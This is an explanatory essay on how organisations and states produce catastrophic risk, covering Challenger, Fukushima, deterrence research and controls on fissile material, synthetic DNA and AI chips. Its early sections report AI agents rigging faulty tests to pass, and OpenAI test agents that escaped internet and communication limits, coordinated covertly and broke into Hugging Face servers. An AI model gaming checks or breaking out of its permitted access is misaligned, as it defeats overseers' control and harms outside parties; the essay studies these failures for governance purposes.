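Asking the models about their conduct was no better at predicting how they would behave. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, yet it cheated in 86% of its programming runs.

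Another change had a much larger effect. Ozer and Nti ran 280 further trials in which they told agents that the specification took priority and that they could leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated. In the matching earlier runs, the five models that had cheated did so 88% of the time. In Clarke's terms, the instruction removed an excuse. It also gave the agents an approved way to stop, which is a remedy drawn from strain theory.

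This result makes the original cheating look less like determined misconduct, because the first instructions gave the agents two conflicting goals without saying which mattered more. But it doesn't show that clear instructions are enough for dangerous tasks. The tasks were small, nobody had told the agents to cause harm, and developers can't foresee every conflict between a goal and a rule. Ozer and Nti suggest checking an agent's work with hidden tests that it cannot see or change. These could detect cheating, rather than just warn the agent that it is being monitored, but Ozer and Nti have not yet tested how well they work.

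## Companies and states as sources of catastrophic risk

A lone attacker needs skill, materials and luck at every step, while a government or large company already has most of what is needed. Governments and companies can also create a catastrophic risk without intending harm or breaking a law. In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled the steps from an idea to a biological catastrophe. They concluded that a few powerful actors were more dangerous than many weak ones because they could complete more of the steps, but that this could change if technology made the steps easier.

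### Kemp's argument about the producers of risk

Luke Kemp, the Cambridge researcher who led the work on *Climate Endgame*, thinks a few organisations produce most catastrophic risk in the ordinary course of business. On the website of CSER, the Cambridge centre where he works, a summary of his article for the BBC traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power". Parr (2025), in *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, quotes him blaming the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

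1. A small number of companies and state bodies produce the main hazards.
2. They conceal much of what they know about the dangers.
3. Few outsiders have the power to stop them.
4. They keep much of the gain, while the public bears most of the possible loss.
5. They therefore create more risk than an informed public would accept.

The premises fit some technologies better than others.

| Premise | Nuclear arsenals | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
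|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Nine states | About 100 producers supply most of the fuel, but billions of people use it | A small number of companies |
| Secrecy | Governments classify their war plans and many accidents | Some oil companies played down what their scientists knew, but the science is now public | Companies publish safety reports but keep most training data and logs private |
| Weak checks | A US president can order a launch without anyone's consent | Many governments limit emissions, but no world body can enforce a limit | Companies still decide for themselves how to run most internal tests |
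| Private gain, public loss | Contractors profit and citizens may gain security, but other countries share the danger | Producers profit and customers get energy, but warming also harms people who use little | Companies and users gain, but people who never use AI share the danger |

The first premise is weakest for fossil fuels. The 2017 Carbon Majors report linked 100 producers, many of them state-owned, to 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. About 90% of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel. The 71% figure helps identify a few places where governments could intervene, but it doesn't show that the producers alone are responsible.

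Nuclear weapons best fit the premise about secrecy, though secrecy doesn't always mean carelessness. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) recounts how physicists planning the first atomic bomb asked in 1942 whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and colleagues later confirmed it in detail, but the public had no say in whether any remaining doubt was acceptable.

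The conclusion also depends on what the public would choose. Kemp suggests that a citizens' jury overseeing the fossil fuel companies would never have let them bury their findings. That is plausible, but someone would first have to make the companies disclose those findings to the jury. Informed citizens might also accept a large risk, and many voters in nuclear-armed states support keeping the weapons.

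Kemp also blames leaders who are narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative. His diagnoses of particular politicians, made from a distance, are weak evidence, and his argument doesn't need them. Even a manager with an ordinary character has reason to take too much risk if outsiders can't stop the organisation and others will bear the losses.

### Rivalry, demand and shared benefits

In Bess's account, states and companies race to develop the same technologies because each fears what will happen if a rival gets there first. Kemp also describes races for arms and status, so the two accounts overlap, but they can lead to different policies. If one company's incentives cause the risk, its own government can change them, but if the cause is rivalry, a rule in one country may leave the lead to another, so the rivals have to agree on limits.

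Consumers also create demand, and many people share the benefits. Fossil fuels have heated homes and powered hospitals, and engineered microbes could make medicines. The introduction to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) attributes systemic risks to poor governance, short-term thinking and a narrow focus on economic output by human beings in general. This wording makes it harder to see who could act. A driver and an oil company both contribute to warming, but only the company can decide whether to open a new field.

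Concentration can also make control easier. Inspectors can visit nine nuclear-armed states or a small number of AI companies, if those states and companies let them in, but they could not watch a million small laboratories. Kemp wants to level the power of these organisations, which could mean giving more people a say in decisions or giving more people the technology. Giving more people the technology would be dangerous in the case of pathogens, because more people could then carry out an attack.

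### How organisations come to accept danger

An organisation can also increase a risk without anyone choosing to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. After several earlier flights, engineers found damage to the rubber seals meant to contain hot gas in the shuttle's booster rockets. Because the shuttles had returned safely, the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the warning. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

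In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the launch had mostly followed the rules. She attributed the decision to the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Punishing rule-breakers would do little to stop this, because the people involved think they are complying.

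A run of successes is weak evidence when failures are rare. There were 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last. If each had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance that all 24 would return safely was:

*0.96²⁴ ≈ 38%*

A manager could therefore have seen only successes at a level of risk that few passengers would accept. The programmer Simon Willison discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Companies may get used to relying on unreliable model outputs as long as no well-publicised disaster follows.

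In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Nuclear power stations have both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so neither is likely to have this kind of accident. Perrow thought that societies should abandon the worst of these technologies, including nuclear power, instead of adding more safety devices, which make a system more complex.

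Researchers at Berkeley replied with studies of organisations that seemed to manage such systems well, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These "high-reliability organisations" look for small failures, reward people who report mistakes, and let the person closest to a problem stop an operation regardless of rank. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found enough serious near-misses to favour Perrow's theory, though none had led to an accidental detonation or war.

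Both theories are hard to refute. Supporters of Perrow can count any accident as confirmation, and supporters of the Berkeley group can say that any organisation that had an accident was not reliable enough. The theories are more useful as sources of questions for investigators, who can draw on Perrow's work to ask whether two parts of a system should be connected at all, and on the Berkeley studies to ask who could have stopped the operation and whether they felt free to do so.

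Strain theory suggests also asking whether staff can reach their targets by permitted means. Volkswagen wanted diesel cars that met strict US pollution limits at an acceptable cost. Its engineers installed software that detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. A fine punishes this behaviour afterwards, but a manager might have prevented it by asking how the cars could meet the target.

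### Japan's nuclear regulators before Fukushima

Regulators are supposed to catch problems that an organisation has stopped noticing, but they can come to serve the industry they supervise, which is known as regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, since regulators may depend on the industry for information, hope to work there later, or answer to a ministry that wants the industry to grow.

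Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, an investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament described several ways in which the agency and other officials had given way to the industry:

- In the early 1990s a government working group considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. It asked the power companies to draft the reasons why they need not.
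- By 2006 the agency and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. The agency didn't make TEPCO fix the problem.
- In 2008 TEPCO's own calculations showed that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, when the plant's defences assumed about 6 metres. The company asked for more research instead of building a higher wall, and gave the agency this figure only four days before the disaster.

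The tsunami flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and three reactors melted down. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Regulatory capture doesn't fully explain the Fukushima accident. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and had the same regulator, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it about 14 metres above the sea, much higher than the tsunami estimates of the time required. A company can do better than a weak regulator demands, but the public can't rely on every company to do so. In 2012 Japan created a new regulator outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power.

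### What deters organisations

Governments often respond to corporate misconduct by raising penalties. In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that a greater chance of being caught deters offenders more than a harsher sentence does. A 50% chance of a $20 million fine and a 5% chance of a $200 million fine each cost a company $10 million on average. If Nagin's finding applies to companies, the more likely, smaller fine should deter more.

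Most of Nagin's evidence concerns individuals and ordinary crimes, so it may not apply. Sally Simpson, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues looked at companies directly in two systematic reviews, published in 2014 and 2016, which combined several dozen studies. They sorted the measures into four types:

| Type of measure | Result |
|---|---|
| New or stricter laws | Little consistent effect on their own |
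| Punishment, such as fines | Little consistent effect on their own |
| Regulation, such as inspections | Mixed, but promising when inspections were regular and regulators also taught companies how to comply |
| Several measures together | The most consistent reduction in offending |

The underlying studies varied in quality and mostly covered violations that regulators can count, such as pollution. They provide little evidence on how to prevent a disaster that has never happened. The results do fit Nagin's finding, since a company that expects regular inspections also expects to be caught.

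Penalties that apply only after a catastrophe are especially uncertain. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives charged over the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, after lower courts had found that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami. A regulator can punish a missed inspection or a hidden test result much more reliably, and before anyone is hurt. Auditors can help find such breaches.

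### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through difficult hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not allowed them to access the internet or communicate with agents on other tasks. They got around both restrictions, exchanged information on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

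OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The significance was not apparent to those who led the response in July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
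| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage in a shared software service | Security staff removed one route, later rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping tests and linked the agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

The timeline of the hacking by OpenAI's agents suggests a familiar organisational failure in which different people each knew part of what was happening. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* instead says the agents hacked through systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing.

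An investigator using Vaughan's approach would ask how often staff had seen agents leave their permitted area before June, and whether each harmless case had made the next seem normal. One decision to continue a test doesn't establish such a pattern. But similar incidents had happened before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

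Research on high-reliability organisations leads to more practical questions, such as whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen in May and whether a junior employee could have stopped the test. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) similarly calls for clear responsibility and a culture in which employees can raise concerns early.

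Perrow's theory fits the shared software service. OpenAI had connected it to the tests so that agents could install programs, and it became a link between agents that were supposed to be separate. The theory fits the agents less well, because Perrow wrote about components that fail and interact by accident, whereas these agents searched for weaknesses and exploited them.

There are also signs of strain. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods. These findings resemble Ozer and Nti's experiment, in which models stopped cheating once they had an approved way to report an impossible task. Better safeguards would still be necessary, but changing the tasks and rewards would give agents less reason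 to try to get around them.

Outside scrutiny depended on the company's consent. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but limited their inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days in OpenAI's offices and relied on AI tools to read the enormous logs. METR's chief scientist said those tools accepted the agents' reasoning too readily. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the inquiry did not cover, was probably more important, according to The Indian Express.

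The case supports Kemp's premise about weak checks more than the one about secrecy. OpenAI published its own mistakes in some detail and let the researchers publish theirs. But Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, complained that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. California has required large developers to report some critical safety incidents since January 2026, though its law defines these narrowly. A company that can choose whether to report an incident partly controls its chance of being caught. METR has asked developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

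### States as offenders

A government can force a company to open its records, but it is much harder to make a powerful state do the same. *The “Responsibility to Prevent”* (2014) addresses this problem for mass atrocities, which governments often commit. In 2005 UN member states accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The article argues that to prevent these crimes, states should rely less on long-term social reform and more on situational crime prevention.

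It divides the offenders into leaders who plan the crimes, officials who pass on orders, and people who do the killing. Other states and international organisations act as guardians. They can threaten leaders with prosecution or sanctions, encourage officials to defect, and protect likely victims with peacekeepers or open borders. They can also use satellites to make crimes harder to hide.

The analogy between companies and states is most useful when it treats a state as a group of people, some of whom can refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a missile warning as a false alarm, although his instruments indicated an American attack. A government could reduce the risk of accidental war by protecting officers who raise doubts, just as a company could protect engineers who do.

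The analogy works less well for guardians. *The "Responsibility to Prevent"* concedes that some comparisons with domestic crime are imperfect because there is no central authority over states, and it leaves aside how to create the political will to act. For nuclear weapons, the states likely to act as guardians are also the likely offenders. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons, and each can veto action against itself. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court. A leader of one of these three countries can therefore expect little chance of punishment, which weakens deterrence because it depends on punishment being certain.

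Coercion could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The article notes that outsiders might stop an atrocity by temporarily escalating an armed conflict. It also lists removing or killing leaders as a possible measure, while warning of legal and political trouble. Either action could start a nuclear war if taken against a nuclear-armed state.

States broadly agree that genocide is wrong in itself, but they have no such agreement about keeping nuclear weapons or building powerful AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, so calling their governments criminals would have little legal basis. It might also make them less willing to negotiate.

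Rival states can instead agree to limits that each can check. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country's inspectors verified the other's destruction of its missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Russia denied the accusation, and no court or police force could compel either side to comply.

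## Controlling scarce inputs: fissile material, synthetic DNA and AI chips

Inspectors could verify the 1987 missile treaty because missiles are large and easy to count. Governments can also act earlier, by controlling the materials and equipment that a dangerous technology requires. These controls work best at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that every user must pass through and that few suppliers control.

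Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why computing power, or compute, might be such a point for AI. They argue first that compute matters, because developers have reliably built more capable models by using more of it. They then name four properties that make it governable:

- Detectability: outsiders can notice that someone has a large amount of it.
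- Excludability: whoever holds it can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability: regulators can measure it and set limits.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies dominate the key stages of production.

A general test needs two more conditions. The input must be necessary for the harm, which is stricter than the claim that compute matters. Substitutes must also be poor, or an attacker will switch to one, as displaced offenders sometimes do. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, the case with the longest record.

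### Fissile material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, so a state has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Few states have the plants to do either.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that don't have nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check these declarations by measuring samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. For each plant, they compare the books with the physical stock:

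*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA compares this difference with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For material that could go almost directly into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month. Critics have long argued that these thresholds are too high because experienced designers need less material.

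Accounting becomes harder as plants get bigger. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan said it could not account for 206 kg at its Tokai plant after 25 years of operation. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kg by recalculating how much had gone into waste or decayed. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out, so inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras and seals.

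The worst failures had other causes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme, partly at one of those sites. The inspectors checked what Iraq declared and had little power to look for anything else. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to take environmental samples. States can choose whether to accept it, and about 140 have.

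The accounting worked in North Korea, where inspectors analysed samples in 1992 and found that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost track of the stockpile because its inspectors could not get in.

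The Iraqi case showed that safeguards were poor at detecting violations, a weakness the Additional Protocol partly fixed. Better detection would not have helped in North Korea, because other governments knew about the problem but could not make the country comply. Safeguards also do not cover most of the world's highly enriched uranium, which belongs to nuclear-armed states.

Still, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. Alliances and political pressure also discouraged states from building them, so the result isn't due to material controls alone. But a state that wants a weapon still has to spend years building plants that others may notice.

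### Synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order know which sequence is being ordered and who is ordering it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the screening process from a supplier's point of view. The company first compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

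Researchers who fund work in this field examined more than 200 points of control other than synthetic DNA, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. They explain in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and that an order for it reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for ordinary equipment. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

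Quantifiability doesn't work well as a condition for controlling DNA. A regulator can set a limit in kilograms for plutonium, but a tiny amount of DNA may be enough to cause harm, because cells can copy it. Control depends more on whether a supplier can recognise a dangerous sequence. For DNA, the condition should therefore be that regulators can distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones, and counting is only one way to do that.

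#### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on DNA and RNA synthesis. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
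- Certified suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code.
- They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test whether screening works.

Researchers who break the rules could lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A May 2025 executive order required officials to replace that framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline by 15 months.

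The policy doesn't bind suppliers that sell only to private customers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would cover every supplier. Gammack supports making the checks a legal duty because companies that skip them can win business from those that do them. NTI reports that major US suppliers have endorsed such a law. These suppliers may also have a commercial motive, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

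Britain has only voluntary screening guidance, published in October 2024. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and update customer information every 18 months. Ministers are considering legislation, according to *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* in The Straits Times. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require all suppliers in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers follow a voluntary industry code. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that states don't have to adopt the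 international technical standard, which has existed since 2024.

US rules can still influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide, so many foreign companies have a reason to qualify. IFP mentions a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to stay eligible for US grants.

#### How much coverage is enough

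According to NTI, members of the consortium that dominates gene synthesis already screen voluntarily. But an attacker needs only one supplier, so a small company matters as much as a large one. IFP therefore sets its targets by number of companies, proposing that 80% of companies should screen by 2030 and that screening should work at 90% of them.

The proposal also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 80% of companies screen, that each catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that an attacker can't tell which companies screen. They would stop 72% of first attempts. If nothing else happened, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. If half of all refusals led to an arrest or made the attacker give up, the chance of eventual success would be:

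*0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5) ≈ 44%*

With 20% coverage, the same calculation gives 90%. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore as important as refusing them. IFP describes a more detailed model with the same structure, in which protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. The exact relationship between coverage and protection depends on assumptions about deterrence that nobody can test well, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

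#### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company has to see the order. The control therefore has to apply to the machine instead of the DNA. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

This is a sensible change of approach, but the policy came after laboratories had bought the first machines. The policy covers only new machines, as Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). It encourages manufacturers to buy back older models but doesn't require them to. IFP says that few machines are in use today and that manufacturers could add controls far more easily now than after selling thousands more. It also says that nobody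 works full-time on securing them.

Attackers might also start from a live pathogen, which would reduce their need for synthetic DNA. IFP considers live samples a comparably important chokepoint.

### AI chips

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 leading chips would use more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much power as a small town. The cluster's owner can cut off any user. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of enriched uranium, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features.

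Data and algorithms have none of these advantages. Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost, as US officials discovered in the 1970s when they failed to restrict a method of encryption. Others can also copy a trained AI model once its developer releases it or someone steals it. Chip controls therefore work mainly before and during training.

#### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the chips most useful for AI, along with equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer, developed slower chips that met the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. Since then policy has changed direction repeatedly:

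- In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, just before companies had to comply.
- In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed the decision that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.
- In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. A rule in January 2026 allowed officials to approve them case by case.

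On the day the President announced that he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department described its case against a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That much uncertainty would be unacceptable for plutonium. Chips are easy to count, but no authority keeps a register of who owns them.

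The reversals suggest that whoever controls the chokepoint must want to keep using it, a condition missing from the original list. Most DNA suppliers favour a screening law because it would bind their competitors. Nvidia loses sales under export controls and has lobbied against them. The controls serve the US government's rivalry with China as much as any concern about catastrophe, so the government can trade them away when its priorities change.

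#### Reporting thresholds

Regulators can also use training compute to decide which models need attention. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

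Similar thresholds remain elsewhere. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Sastry and colleagues warn that training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

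#### Proposals for verification

Export rules and thresholds both depend on knowing where chips are and what they are doing. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

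*maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2*

An answer within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. That can show whether the chip is in roughly the right region, but not how it is being used.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips are being used to train. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, while the developer kept a full record of the training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and test whether their snapshots matched the record. States would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on undeclared chips. The scheme resembles IAEA safeguards and has similar weaknesses. It would work best on declared data centres, and a state could refuse to let inspectors in. No government has tried it on a large scale.

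### Comparing the inputs

The table scores each input on the six conditions. Climate engineering by stratospheric aerosol injection is included as a counter-case.

| Condition | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | AI chips | Aerosol material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the harm | Strong | Partial: live pathogens are another starting point | Strong for training, weaker for using a finished model | Partial: several substances could work |
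| Detectable | Partial: hidden plants are hard to find | Partial: suppliers see orders, but outsiders don't | Strong for large data centres, weak for single chips | Weak on the ground, strong once a large programme begins |
| Excludable | Strong | Partial: benchtop machines reduce suppliers' control | Partial: smugglers resell chips | Weak |
| Countable | Strong, except at very large plants | Weak: content matters more than amount | Strong, but nobody keeps a full count | Weak: industry handles huge amounts |
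| Few suppliers | Strong | Partial: about 200 companies | Strong | Weak |
| Poor substitutes | Strong | Partial | Weak over time: better algorithms need fewer chips | Weak |

These scores are judgements, and adding them up would repeat the mistake of multiplying scores for hazard and vulnerability. One weak condition can make a control fail even if it is strong on all the others. Chips score well on several rows, but the last row could cancel much of the benefit.

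Aerosol injection would usually use sulphur dioxide or another sulphur compound. Oil and gas refineries produce tens of millions of tonnes of sulphur every year, and farmers need it for fertiliser. No government could restrict it enough to prevent climate engineering without disrupting agriculture. Since 2022 a small American company has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate.

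A stratospheric aerosol programme large enough to affect the climate would need a scarcer input, specialised aircraft. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that existing aircraft could not do the job, and that a newly designed fleet would have to make about 4,000 flights in its first year and more in each year after that. Other states would almost certainly notice that many flights. Aircraft and flights are therefore better targets for control, but controlling them would require an agreement between governments, because a state with a capable aerospace industry could build the fleet itself.

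### How quickly controls decay

The main objection to controlling inputs is that technology gets cheaper, so an input that is scarce today may be common in ten years. How quickly this happens varies greatly between inputs. Controls on fissile material weaken least over time, because physics sets the amount a weapon needs and no design can bring it close to zero. But enrichment has become easier. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older diffusion plants and fit into smaller buildings, which are harder to find.

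Synthetic DNA gets cheaper every year. IFP reports that the material for one small viral genome cost $300,000 in 2002, when scientists first built it, and now costs less than $1,000. The price has fallen by an average of about a fifth each year.

AI is changing much faster. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. Their plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months. As the compute needed falls, capable models can stay below a threshold based on training compute. The final training run for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet a reasoning model built on V3 rivalled a leading American system on several tests in January 2025.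 But DeepSeek's founder had said that restrictions on chips, rather than money, were his main problem, so the export controls were having some effect.

A simple formula gives the life of a fixed threshold:

*years = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(k)*

Here *C* is the compute a capability needs when it first appears, *T* is the threshold, and *k* is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, ten times a threshold of 10²⁶.

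- If the requirement falls threefold a year, developers can reach the same capability below the threshold after 2.1 years.
- If it falls sixfold a year, they can do so after 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵, would add only 2.1 years in the first case and 1.3 in the second. It would also bring many more developers under the rule, most of them with harmless models.

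The cost of training falls faster than the compute required, because chips improve too. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. If the compute required also fell threefold each year, a $100 million training run would cost roughly $1.5 million after three years. If it fell sixfold each year, the run would cost under $200,000. By then export controls would have little effect on that capability, because a buyer would need so few chips.

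Despite this calculation, thresholds are still useful because the first developers to reach a new capability will probably use a great deal of compute, and a threshold can direct a regulator's attention to them. But it can't control the spread of the capability once others catch up. To extend coverage, a regulator has to revise the threshold regularly or add tests of what models can do, as the repeated changes to US computer controls in the 1990s also suggest.

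### Buying time

Supporters accept much of this objection but reply that delay is still valuable. IFP argues that vaccines, protective equipment and other defences are the lasting solution to engineered pandemics, but will take years to develop and distribute. Covid-19 vaccines were rolled out faster than any earlier vaccine, but poor countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Screening is meant to delay attackers until the defences are ready.

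The value of delaying attackers depends on whether anyone builds defences in the meantime. Suppose that the ability to cause a pandemic will be widespread in three years and that good defences will take six, leaving the world exposed for three years. If the chance of an attack is 2% in each of those years, the total risk is about 6%. A control that delays attackers by two years cuts the exposure to one year and the risk to 2%. But if governments respond by putting off the defences by two years as well, the exposure returns to three years and the benefit disappears. If nobody builds defences, the control only postpones the danger.

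Time can also allow a political solution. Libya sought nuclear weapons for decades and bought centrifuge parts from a smuggling network, but made slow progress. In 2003, before it had produced a weapon, its government gave up the programme in exchange for better relations with the West. The shortage of material left time for this decision but didn't cause it.

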